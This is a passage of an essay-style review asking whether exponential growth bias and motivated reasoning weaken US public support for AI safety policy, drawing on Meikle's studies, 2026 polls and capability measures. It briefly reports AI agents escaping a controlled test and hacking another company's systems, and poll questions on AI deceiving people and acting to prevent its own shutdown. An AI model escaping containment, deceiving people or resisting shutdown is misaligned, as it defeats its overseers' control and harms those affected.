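# Cognitive biases about technology and public support for AI safety policy

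## The claim that bias makes the public complacent, and what polls show

A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that many people make in the same direction. Two such biases are relevant to how people think about fast-moving technology. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. For example, a saver might greatly underestimate what forty years of compound interest will earn. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the most accurate one, as when a smoker finds a flaw in every study linking smoking to lung cancer.

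Both errors seem capable of doing harm when people think about artificial intelligence (AI). Its abilities have grown quickly, and some frightening forecasts predict mass unemployment, loss of human control over AI systems or, at worst, human extinction. If people misjudge the speed and recoil from the forecasts, they may worry less than they should and see little reason to support AI safety policy. Such policy aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI through measures such as mandatory testing, audits, a slowdown or a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

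Better charts might build support for regulation if the public is complacent because it cannot picture fast growth, but they would be the wrong remedy if the public is already worried.

### Where the argument comes from

The psychology behind the argument comes from *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Utah's business school. It describes six online studies of American adults, each with between 213 and 909 participants. Meikle recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and paid each of them between 10 and 30 cents. Such volunteers serve well enough for comparing two versions of a question, but they are a poor guide to what the American public as a whole believes. This matters because Meikle's conclusions are about "people" in general.

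He proposed that people, on average, underestimate what AI can do now and will be able to do later. He also proposed that people accept arguments about how fast technology is progressing but reject the unpleasant implications. He reported support for both propositions, though two of his specific predictions failed. One was that lay people would expect human-level AI later than experts do.

Meikle saw mostly commercial risks. A manager who expects a technology to arrive later than it does will start preparing too late, and a competitor will get there first. He gives the example of a self-driving car that is 34% as capable as a human driver. Someone who expects linear progress would think the car has a long way to go, but if progress is exponential, it is one tripling away from parity. He also discussed unemployment and human extinction at some length, and closed with a few remarks for governments.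 He argued that raising awareness is a logical first step because warning about changes that never come does far less harm than failing to prepare for changes that do. None of his six studies tests that judgement, and he did not measure how much his participants worried about AI or whether they wanted a law about it.

The shorter and better-known version appeared in 2024 as *Unaware and Unaccepting*, a six-page article by Meikle and Bonner in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*. Bryan Bonner, of the University of Utah, had chaired Meikle's dissertation committee, and Meikle was by then an assistant professor of business at the University of Kansas. According to an April 2024 University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, they ran two experiments with several hundred participants in the United States. They concluded that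 exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate AI, and that people reject the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they have chosen the growth rate themselves. For one question, participants imagined a future 20 years away in which AIs equal humans in intelligence, and said how positive they felt about it.

In the release, Meikle says more bluntly that because people want humans to stay superior, there is a chance that "we are sticking our head in the sand." He also offers a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times, and says the penny would end up worth more than 184 billion dollars. The actual sum is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

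The research examines how people judge AI, not votes or laws, so drawing conclusions about public policy from these experiments requires further steps in the argument. A reader of the release could easily assume that the biases explain why so little is being done, because it opens by noting that many scientists see AI as a threat and that very little is under way to make it safe.

### The argument in six premises

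The premises below make up the full argument that cognitive bias weakens public support for AI safety policy. Each could be false, and it helps to know in advance what evidence would show that.

1. AI advances exponentially, in the sense that some measure of its ability grows by a roughly constant percentage in each period. A measure that rose by equal amounts instead, or levelled off, would count against this. So would the lack of any measure that tracks what people care about. Meikle leans heavily on computing power per dollar, which is an input, and an input can double on schedule while usefulness does not.

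2. People underestimate exponential growth. This fails if people guess about right, if they err as often on the high side, or if the error disappears once they have a graph or a calculator in front of them. Meikle concedes that people who forecast AI can do the sums and need not rely on intuition.

3. So people underestimate AI. The step works only if people form their expectations of AI by extrapolating a growth rate. Many may form them from films, headlines or an afternoon with a chatbot, in which case they could be hopeless at compound growth and still be right about AI, or expect too much of it. Lay forecasts that match those of experts, or come earlier, would count against the premise. Forecasts that match what later happened would count more.

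4. People also resist unwelcome implications. The evidence against this would be people who find a grim forecast as believable as a cheerful one resting on the same facts. A lower rating for the grim forecast is not quite enough to prove the premise, since the grim forecast may be the less probable of the two.

5. So people worry too little. High measured worry counts against this on its face. Worry can also arise without any view on the pace of progress: someone may think AI mediocre and still fear what an employer or a swindler will do with it.

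6. So people support safety policy less than they would if they were better informed. A poll cannot settle this, because it records what people think now and the premise is about what they would think under other conditions. The proper test is an experiment in which researchers give accurate information about AI progress to some people, chosen at random, and compare their support for a policy with everyone else's. If the information changed beliefs and left support where it was, the premise would fail. It would lose most of its interest, too, if support were already so high that there was little left to gain.

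The argument gives two separate reasons why people would worry too little, that they misjudge growth and that they dislike bad news, and only one of these has to be true. But the argument also depends on the claims about worry and policy support, neither of which Meikle's dissertation tests.

### Concern, priority and support

"Worry too little" hides several different things, and most confusion about public opinion on AI comes from running them together.

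Complacency means being less concerned about a risk than the evidence warrants, and people disagree about how much concern the evidence on AI warrants. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Mild concern about AI would be complacent by Hubinger's standard and excessive by Trump's. Alarm means only strong concern about a risk, and judging whether it is excessive requires the same disputed standard.

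The other terms are easier to measure. Perceived risk is how likely and how harmful a person judges a danger to be. Salience is how high a person ranks an issue among those they want the government to act on. Policy support is stated approval of a specific policy.

A hospital clerk who thinks there is a one in three chance that AI will do catastrophic harm has a high perceived risk. If she tells a pollster that companies should have to pass safety tests before they release a new system, her policy support is high as well. But if she says her rent and the price of her mother's prescriptions will decide her vote, and doesn't mention AI, the issue has low salience for her, and a candidate could ignore her views on it without losing her vote. Whether she is complacent depends on which of these three measures the word refers to, and on how much attention the evidence warrants.

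Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) make a similar separation in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They distinguish what people think about something (the cognitive part of an attitude) from how they feel about it (the affective part) and what they do (the behavioural part), and write that neither thoughts nor feelings translate directly into action. Using a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, they also found that the great majority of questions in public opinion surveys addressed the cognitive part. The research therefore covers what people believe about AI much more than what they would do about it, including how they would vote.

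### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

The polls of that autumn came during an unusual run of news about AI risk. Over the summer OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had revealed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and leaders of the big AI companies called for a slower pace. The Straits Times reported that 69% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September said they had followed the news of those calls. The recent coverage may have raised the levels of concern reported below.

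The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. It drew them from a probability-based panel, whose members are picked at random rather than volunteering, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% think AI in the United States is developing too quickly. Respondents could answer "too fast", "about right" (27%) or "too slow" (8%), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

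The same interviewers asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults called it "extremely" or "very" important to ensure that AI stays under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. Few people would argue for AI outside human control, and respondents could call every aim very important without having to choose among them. Still, only about half rated promoting technological innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

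Two weeks later, from 9 to 13 October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults, also from a probability-based panel, with a margin of error of 2 points. According to ABC's report, carried by The Pulse of NH, 57% said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good, while 50% said it is good for them personally. When asked how great a risk the growth of AI poses of several harms, 73% answered "high risk" for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the elimination of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for human extinction.

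That last figure is the smallest of the five, but it is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the public is complacent. One in three adults sees a high risk that AI will cause human extinction. About the same share, 34%, sees a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier.

The results depend a good deal on the answer options. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported by The Straits Times, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while the remaining half were not sure or gave no answer. The negative share was much higher in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, where almost everybody picked a side. Critics outnumbered enthusiasts in both polls, but the polls differ on how many people have made up their minds, and a two-way question doesn't show how firmly people hold the view they choose.

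The share of people who see a risk of extinction also depends on which answers are counted. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), a second-hand account, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. These groups total 63%, nearly double the 33% who said "high risk" in the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%, within a few points of the ABC/Post/Ipsos figure. The two polls agree more closely than their headlines suggest, and a fair reading of both is that about a third of adults see a serious risk.

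The broadest policy questions draw the largest majorities. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 66% want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. Among frequent AI users, 62% want more. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, two-thirds of adults said the federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount. Democrats wanted more regulation than Republicans did, but majorities of both chose "not enough".

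The majorities shrink when the questions are more specific. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, that helps explain the drop. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But most also thought that the United States must develop AI, and do so faster than China, and very few wanted to stop development completely.

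Different pollsters asked these questions of different samples, so the drop from 66% to 55% to 48% is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason for caution about inferring policy support from headline results. A respondent can favour "more regulation" without having any particular law in mind, and could oppose every bill proposed. Policy support in the stricter sense means approval of a specific measure. The questions about a slowdown and a pause come closest to measuring that, and on those the public is split or narrowly in favour, with many undecided.

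### Which way opinion has moved

Concern rose during 2026, but by less than one might expect from the news. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that 60% favoured more regulation to limit AI's potential negative impact on society, so the October figure is six points higher. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who see a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. A three-point change between polls of about that size could be chance. In a January Fox News poll, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59% said AI was moving too quickly, 33% said it was moving at the right pace and 6% said too slowly. AP-NORC's 64% in September suggests a modest rise, but the comparison is loose because the pollsters differ.

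The short poll series do not show that opinion had earlier been moving the other way. Gallup (2026), which surveys Americans on AI with Bentley University, found that attitudes became less positive in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. Meikle's 2018 dissertation cited a Gallup survey in which 75% of respondents were optimistic about what AI would do for their own lives. The claim that the public is complacent fits those respondents much better, and part of the problem with the argument may be that it describes Americans as they were before they had used chatbots.

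The claim may also describe other countries better than the United States. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Great Britain. Their review dates from January 2025 and concentrates on North America and Europe, and they do not claim it is systematic, so it supports little more than a broad contrast. Even that contrast is awkward for the argument, because Meikle and Bonner write of *human* biases. If people everywhere misjudge exponential growth, that shared error cannot by itself explain why Americans are gloomier about AI than Indians. Other factors would have to explain the difference, such as what people have heard, what they stand to gain, and how far they trust the companies and officials in charge.

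### Where AI ranks among voters' issues

Measuring an issue's salience requires making people choose among issues, as Navigator Research did when it asked respondents to pick the five that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% included AI in their five. The share reached 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest growth of any issue the group tested that year. AI was then level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

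Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which the firm prepared in March for the advocacy group America Is All In, used a stricter method. In a "maxdiff" exercise, respondents see a few issues at a time and say which matters most and which least, so they can't rate every issue as vital. AI ranked 30th out of 40 issues, but it was gaining importance faster than any other issue the firm tracked. Both groups have political aims, but they used different methods and both found that AI ranks low and is rising quickly.

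Polls around the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave a firmer test, and AI did not rank near the top of voters' concerns. In October, the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that the economy led for voters of both parties. On the eve of the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited an AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 people who voted, about 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), which leaves around 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including AI.

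The same survey asked voters both whether AI was harmful and how much it mattered to their vote. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about 6 in 10 voters said AI will do more to hurt society, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote. About 9 in 10 called the cost of living "crucial" or "major", though combining two answers makes that figure higher. A quarter is a large share for an issue that 7% had put among their top five less than a year before, but it is less than half the share who think AI is harmful.

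Even this quarter should not be counted as a bloc of AI safety voters, because "AI" on a list of issues can mean several things, including, in 2026, local data centers. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 72% opposed the construction of a data center in their own community. When Navigator Research asked people for their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, a category that combined threats to humanity with scams, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. The economy was chosen by 35%, as were effects on society such as fake content and students who fail to learn. Preventing catastrophe is therefore less salient than AI as a whole, but these figures do not show by how much.

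If the six premises held, we would expect the public to worry little about AI. But in the autumn of 2026, most American adults thought AI was moving too fast, about a third saw a high risk of extinction, and two-thirds wanted more regulation. Voters still ranked AI well below the economy, which may itself be complacent given what may be at stake. Exponential growth bias could contribute to that ranking if voters think the danger is real but several decades off. That explanation depends on when voters expect the danger, though, and their level of worry can't confirm or refute it. Distrust of both parties could also explain the ranking, without any bias. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 49% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI, and voters who expect nothing from either party on an issue have little reason to base their vote on it.

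## Exponential growth bias

The second of the six premises has the most evidence. In the 1970s, psychologists began testing whether people underestimate exponential growth, and economists later studied it because the same error can cost savers and borrowers a lot of money. Their experiments show that most people guess too low, often by a huge margin. It is less clear how much those guesses matter once people can look up the answer.

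Exponential growth is hard to judge because most of it comes at the end. Meikle gives the example of a disease that starts with one person and doubles every day. By day 27 it has infected less than 1% of the world's population, and a week later it has infected everybody.

People with exponential growth bias add where they should multiply. Suppose $100 earns 10% a year. Someone who expects the first year's $10 of interest to repeat every year will predict a balance of $300 after 20 years. The account would hold $673, because each year's interest also earns interest (compounding). Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define the bias as a tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when assessing them "intuitively". The definition covers only people's guesses, since someone who calculates the answer with the right formula will not make the error.

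### From pollution figures to household debt

The research goes back to a 1975 experiment by the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria. They gave participants a pollution index that rose by a factor of about 2.7 every year and asked them to predict its value in the tenth year. The correct answer was about 22,000. According to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

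Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people correctly continued the series at a steady rate, but that the rate was far too low. If a series multiplies by e^b at every step, people continue it as though it multiplied by roughly e^(βb). *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that β was typically below 0.2, so people would typically continue a series that doubles at every step as though it grew by 15% or less per step. In the same study, showing people more of the series did not improve their guesses.

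Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. That experiment alone would be weak evidence for the bias, but other researchers have found the same error with different questions. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), McKenzie and Liersch report that most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. In March 2020, Americans who estimated coronavirus cases for each of the previous five days underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average, according to *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*.

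Stango and Zinman brought the bias into economics, using a question about a loan repaid monthly over a year from national surveys of household finances in 1977 and 1983. They inferred from the answers what interest rate people thought they were paying, and 98% of people put it too low. For example, someone who borrows $1,000 and repays it in twelve instalments of $100 pays $200 on top of the loan, which looks like 20% interest. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Stango and Zinman found that households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences.

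The loan question is an imperfect test of the bias. It requires several steps of arithmetic, the answer may reflect beliefs about typical interest rates, and respondents had no financial reason to get it right. Levy and Tasoff (2016) raised these objections in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* and designed a more direct measure.

### A model of partial accuracy

Levy and Tasoff describe each person by a single number, a, which stands for how accurately the person perceives compounding. The person acts as though a share a of the interest rate compounds, while the remainder earns the same flat amount every period. If one dollar grows at rate r for t periods, someone with accuracy a expects it to become:

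(1 + a·r)^t + (1 − a)·r·t

Suppose a dollar doubles every year for 20 years, so that r is 100% and t is 20. A person with a = 1 perceives growth correctly and expects $1,048,576. A person with a = 0 ignores compounding, adds a dollar a year and expects $21. A person with a = 0.5 expects about $3,335, which is only 0.3% of the correct amount. Even a person with a = 0.9 expects only about $376,000, or about 36% of the correct amount.

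The errors are much smaller when growth is slow. At 5% for 20 periods, a person who ignores compounding falls 25% short, and one with a = 0.9 falls only 5% short. After a single period there is no error, whatever the value of a, because no interest has compounded yet. But the 1975 model implies that people will be wrong even after one period. Levy and Tasoff tested this by asking what $100 would be worth after one period at 4%, and about three-quarters of participants correctly answered $104.

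The participants were 569 American adults from a panel whose members a research firm had selected at random. In a typical question, one asset started at $100 and grew by 10% each period while another did not grow, and participants had to say how much the second would have to be worth for the two to be equal after 20 periods. The correct answer is $673. Participants had a week to finish, could use any tools they liked, and earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. The median value of a was 0.53, which corresponds to an answer of about $375. A third of participants had an a of zero, and only 4% were fully accurate.

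The model also predicts when people will guess too *high*, which a general reluctance to name large numbers would not explain. An investment that gains 100% one year and loses 50% the next ends where it started, but the average of those two rates is a 25% gain, so someone who ignores compounding will expect a profit. When Levy and Tasoff asked a question of this kind, in which the true growth was zero, 58% of participants expected the asset to gain value, 22% expected it to lose value, and 20% answered correctly.

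### Meikle's bank deposit

Meikle measured the bias in the third study of his dissertation, with 455 participants. He told them that a bank would give them $1 to deposit and pay a fixed return on it every year, and he listed the balance after each of the first few years. Each participant saw one of six rates of return and guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years. Meikle wanted their intuitions, so he asked them not to use a calculator or scratch paper.

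| Yearly return | Correct balance after 20 years | Median error after 20 years | Guessed too low, 20 years | Guessed too low, 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | $3.73 | 61.0% | 79.2% |
| 25% | $86.74 | $66 | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | $3,285 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | $1.03 million | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 250% | $76.1 billion | $76.1 billion | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 500% | $3.66 quadrillion | $3.66 quadrillion | 98.6% | 94.5% |

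The bias was weakest at a 10% return over 20 years, where about six in ten participants guessed too low. The p-value for that result is .053, just above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance, although Meikle later describes the underestimation at 10% as significant. The evidence is much stronger over 40 years and at higher rates. At returns of 50% and above, more than 90% of participants guessed too low over both periods.

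Meikle concluded that people become less accurate as growth speeds up. Errors rose as a share of the correct balance, from 55% at a 10% return to 76% at 25% and 99% at 50%. This is better evidence than the rise in dollar errors, which would occur even if everybody always guessed half the correct balance. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found a similar pattern with infectious disease. 65% of participants underestimated the total when cases grew by 9% a day, and 90% did when cases grew by 26% a day. At the faster rate, the median guess was 15,000, while the correct total was 999,253.

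Meikle's discussion of his results makes the errors look smaller than the table does. For the 100% return, he writes that participants underestimated the 20-year balance by 203% on average. The figure exceeds 100% because he divides the shortfall by the guess instead of by the correct answer. He explains that if the correct answer were 100, the average guess would have been 33. But the median error was $1.03 million out of $1.05 million, which suggests that a typical participant guessed about 2% of the correct balance.

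The mean and the median differ so much because a few high guesses raise the mean. In the 40-year results for the same rate, for example, all but four of the 78 participants guessed too low. If those four had been exactly right and the other 74 had answered zero, the average guess would still have been about 5% of the correct balance, close to the 6.3% Meikle reports. The median is therefore the better guide to how most people did, and it makes the bias look considerably worse.

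The University of Kansas press release valued a penny doubled 64 times at 184 billion dollars, which is a million times too low. The correct value is 2^64 pennies, or 18,446,744,073,709,551,616, which is about 184 quadrillion dollars. Teichman and Zamir give that number less one as the total grains in the chessboard legend, in which one grain on the first square doubles on each of the other 63. The release's figure has the right first three digits, so whoever supplied it probably did the calculation correctly and then misread the size of the result. The error shows that large numbers can cause trouble even after someone has done the calculation. The penny would reach 184 billion dollars after about 44 doublings. Meikle's advice to take the penny over a billion dollars still holds, because the penny is worth more from the 37th doubling onwards.

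### Ignorance, doubt and difficult sums

A person without this bias can still underestimate exponential growth because they don't know the growth rate. A dollar that grows by 50% a year becomes $3,325 after 20 years, but someone who believes the rate is 25% will expect $87 even with perfect arithmetic, which is 38 times too low. If the rate really is 25%, someone who knows this but ignores compounding will expect $6 instead of $87, which is 14 times too low. Being wrong about the rate can therefore cause a larger error than the bias. Meikle avoided this problem by telling participants the rate, but nobody can tell the public how fast AI will improve.

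People may also doubt that the growth will continue. Schonger and Sele point out that most exponential growth has some limit, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect. A logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, may therefore describe such growth better over long periods. A person can expect AI progress to slow down, rightly or wrongly, without misjudging compound growth.

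Meikle's bank promised its return every year, which should have ruled out such doubts. But at the highest rate, the correct balance after 40 years is about 13 nonillion dollars (13 followed by 30 zeros), and some participants may have given a lower figure because no bank could pay that much. The results for returns of 10% and 25% are better evidence of the bias because they involve more believable sums.

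Finally, compound growth is hard to calculate mentally. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, measured how much of the error comes from this difficulty. They gave 76 business students at a German university 14 questions about household finance, first without a calculator and then with one. On the simplest questions, such as the future value of a single investment, the share of answers within 10% of the correct figure rose from 11% without a calculator to 89% with one. Most of the error on these questions therefore came from computation, at least among students who had learned the formula.

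Difficulty with arithmetic alone should produce guesses that are too high about as often as guesses that are too low, but without a calculator, the students' median answer to questions about future values was 54% too low. They had to guess because the sums were difficult, and exponential growth bias made their guesses too low. On the hardest questions, which involved paying into a savings plan every year, the calculator raised the share of nearly correct answers only from 2% to 10%, because most students did not know how to set up the calculation.

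### When graphs and calculators are available

Meikle concedes that people who forecast AI can do the calculations, and a bias that disappears as soon as someone does them might not affect public opinion much.

Levy and Tasoff's experiment suggests that access to tools is not enough to remove exponential growth bias. Participants could have used a calculator or asked a friend for help, but their median accuracy was still 0.53. The 6% who reported using an online calculator had a median of 0.96, compared with 0.56 for the rest. Some of that gap may exist because people who understand compounding are more likely to look for a calculator. The low pay may also have discouraged effort, and people might take more care over a mortgage.

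Graphs did not help much either. Levy and Tasoff showed 185 of their participants a graph of how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rates, and these participants did no better than those who saw no graph. Levy and Tasoff suspect that the people who could have used the graph already had better tools. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) had earlier found that people underestimated growth whether they saw it as numbers or as a graph. Other ways of presenting growth may work better.

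Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between accuracy and education. Accuracy also did not depend on whether participants could answer the one-period question about $100 at 4%, which tests basic understanding of interest. The German students averaged 9.3 out of 10 on a numeracy test but still guessed far too low without a calculator. The economist Gopi Shah Goda and colleagues found that the bias predicts how much people save for retirement, even after accounting for their cognitive ability and financial literacy.

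Mathematical knowledge may reduce the bias. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend the trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, and the error was smaller among those who knew more mathematics. This is compatible with Levy and Tasoff's result, since someone can spend many years in education without studying exponential functions.

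People also have to realise that they need help, but many are too confident in their guesses. When the German students worked without a calculator, they put the chance that an answer was within 10% of the truth at 37% on average, but only 8% of their answers were that close. They also overrated the calculator. On the hardest questions, they were willing to pay an average of €8.65 to use it, although it raised their earnings by only €1.62, and with it they gave their answers a 59% chance of being that close, when only 10% were. In *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2017) likewise found that people overestimated both their own answers and their ability to reach the right ones with a spreadsheet. Overconfidence gives people little reason to check their guesses, and can lead those who do check to trust a wrong result.

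It can be more effective to give people the answer. In later work on American loans, Stango and Zinman found evidence that lenders could no longer take advantage of the bias where authorities enforced a law requiring them to disclose interest rates. Borrowers did not need to get better at judging compound interest, because they could read the rate in the contract. A published forecast of AI progress could similarly spare members of the public from having to extrapolate, if they accepted it. The bias could still affect their beliefs if they dismissed the forecast because it was far above their own guess. Meikle's third study cannot show how often that happens, because he gave his participants no forecast.

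## Whether the public underestimates AI progress

Exponential growth bias can distort people's expectations of AI only if AI improves exponentially. In the University of Kansas release, Meikle says AI has done so "in tandem with computing speed", but computing speed is only an input. Two organisations now measure what AI systems can do, and their results follow differently shaped curves.

### Whether AI progress is exponential

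To measure AI progress, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. It then estimates how long a task can take people before the system's success rate falls to 50%, and calls that length the system's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

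Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many standard tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The group's September 2026 analysis of the index found that the best score had risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

Between the same two models, METR's horizon became 61 times as long and Epoch's index gained 24 points. Both measurements can be right, because a fixed gain on the index can correspond to a doubling of the horizon, just as each extra point of earthquake magnitude means ten times as much shaking. A 61-fold increase is about six doublings, so each doubling went with roughly four points on the index. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would mean the horizon doubles every three and a half months, which is close to what METR and others have measured.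 This conversion is tentative because it rests on only two models.

The unit matters because exponential growth bias can only affect people who think in a unit that compounds. Suppose AI systems can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every four months. After two years, or six doublings, it will reach 64 hours. Someone who expects it to grow by one hour every four months will predict seven. But someone who thinks each new chatbot is better than the last by about the same amount, and expects this to continue, would make fairly accurate predictions on Epoch's scale. It is unclear which way most people think about AI, or whether they extrapolate at all.

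The first premise holds for at least one serious measure of ability, but it is much less certain for the things people worry about. A system with a 64-hour horizon is not 64 times as likely to put someone out of work as one with a one-hour horizon, and METR's tasks are weak evidence of how AI would affect nursing or plumbing. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could not currently check the 64-hour horizon in the example.

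### What people thought AI could do in 2017

In the first study, on 19 September 2017, Meikle asked 213 participants about abilities directly, without mentioning growth rates. Participants gave the year they expected computers or robots to be able to do each of twelve tasks, "or to have already completed" them. They could also answer "never". Meikle counted four of the tasks as already done.

| Task | Median answer | Year done, according to Meikle | Answered "never" |
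|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image matching contest | 2020 | 2015 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2030 | 2016 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2020 | 2017 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2020 | 2017 | 5% |

More than half of the participants placed each task in the future, which Meikle took as support for his hypothesis that people underestimate what AI can already do. The strength of that support depends on whether AI had actually done the tasks.

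There is strong evidence that AI can beat professionals at poker. In early 2017, a program called Libratus played four professionals for 20 days and finished more than $1.7 million ahead in hypothetical money, while all four lost. An AI had also beaten humans in an image recognition contest in 2015. The evidence that AI can find errors in legal documents is weaker. It comes from a news report that software could analyse contracts as accurately as lawyers in a tenth of the time, which is not quite the same task.

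Meikle's date for the cancer task is the furthest from the median answer and has the weakest evidence. Meikle relied on a television report about Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A cancer centre in North Carolina gave Watson data from 1,000 patients, and in 99% of cases it found the same treatments as the doctors. But recommending a treatment for a cancer that doctors have already diagnosed is different from identifying the type of cancer.

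Watson's record was also poor. About two weeks before Meikle ran the study, an investigation by the medical news site STAT found Watson "still struggling with the basic step of learning about different forms of cancer", as quoted in Slashdot's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. According to Fortune (2018), STAT later obtained documents that described "unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". IBM staff and doctors had trained the system on hypothetical cases instead of real patients. IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date, and no patients came to harm. But the allegations dated from 2016, the year Meikle counts the task as done. Some narrower program may have met the wording by then, although he cites none. The participants who answered 2030 may have been closer to the truth than the answer key.

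Excluding the cancer task, the median participant's estimates were three to five years too late, and 2020 is the kind of round number people choose to mean "soon". Someone who had missed the news about a poker tournament would also have given this answer without misjudging any growth rate. The study shows that many people were unaware of recent achievements, but it does not establish why.

Meikle included four tasks that computers had clearly not done, which allowed participants to overestimate AI as well as underestimate it. The typical participant did not overestimate it, as the median answers were 2030 for hosting a game show, 2050 for organising a fundraiser, and "never" for both writing a blockbuster screenplay and founding a religion.

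His case is now stronger on at least one of the remaining tasks, which he classed as debatable in 2017. The median participant expected that by 2030 computers would write programs that 100 random people judged comparable to those of humans, and 15% said computers never would. By May 2026, METR had measured a system that succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. Nobody has run the test with 100 judges, but 2030 now looks several years too late.

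A newer quiz, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives a more mixed picture. The pollster surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, for a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, and asked them which of 16 things AI could already do. Of the respondents, 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got fewer than 8. Many knew that AI can translate correctly and that it cannot run a successful company. Just under half gave the right answer about its ability to deceive people, and fewer did so about its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. People therefore seem to know least about the abilities that matter most for safety. However, the pollster had to decide what counted as right, as Meikle did, and it is harder to establish whether AI has those two abilities than whether it can play poker.

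### When people expect human-level AI

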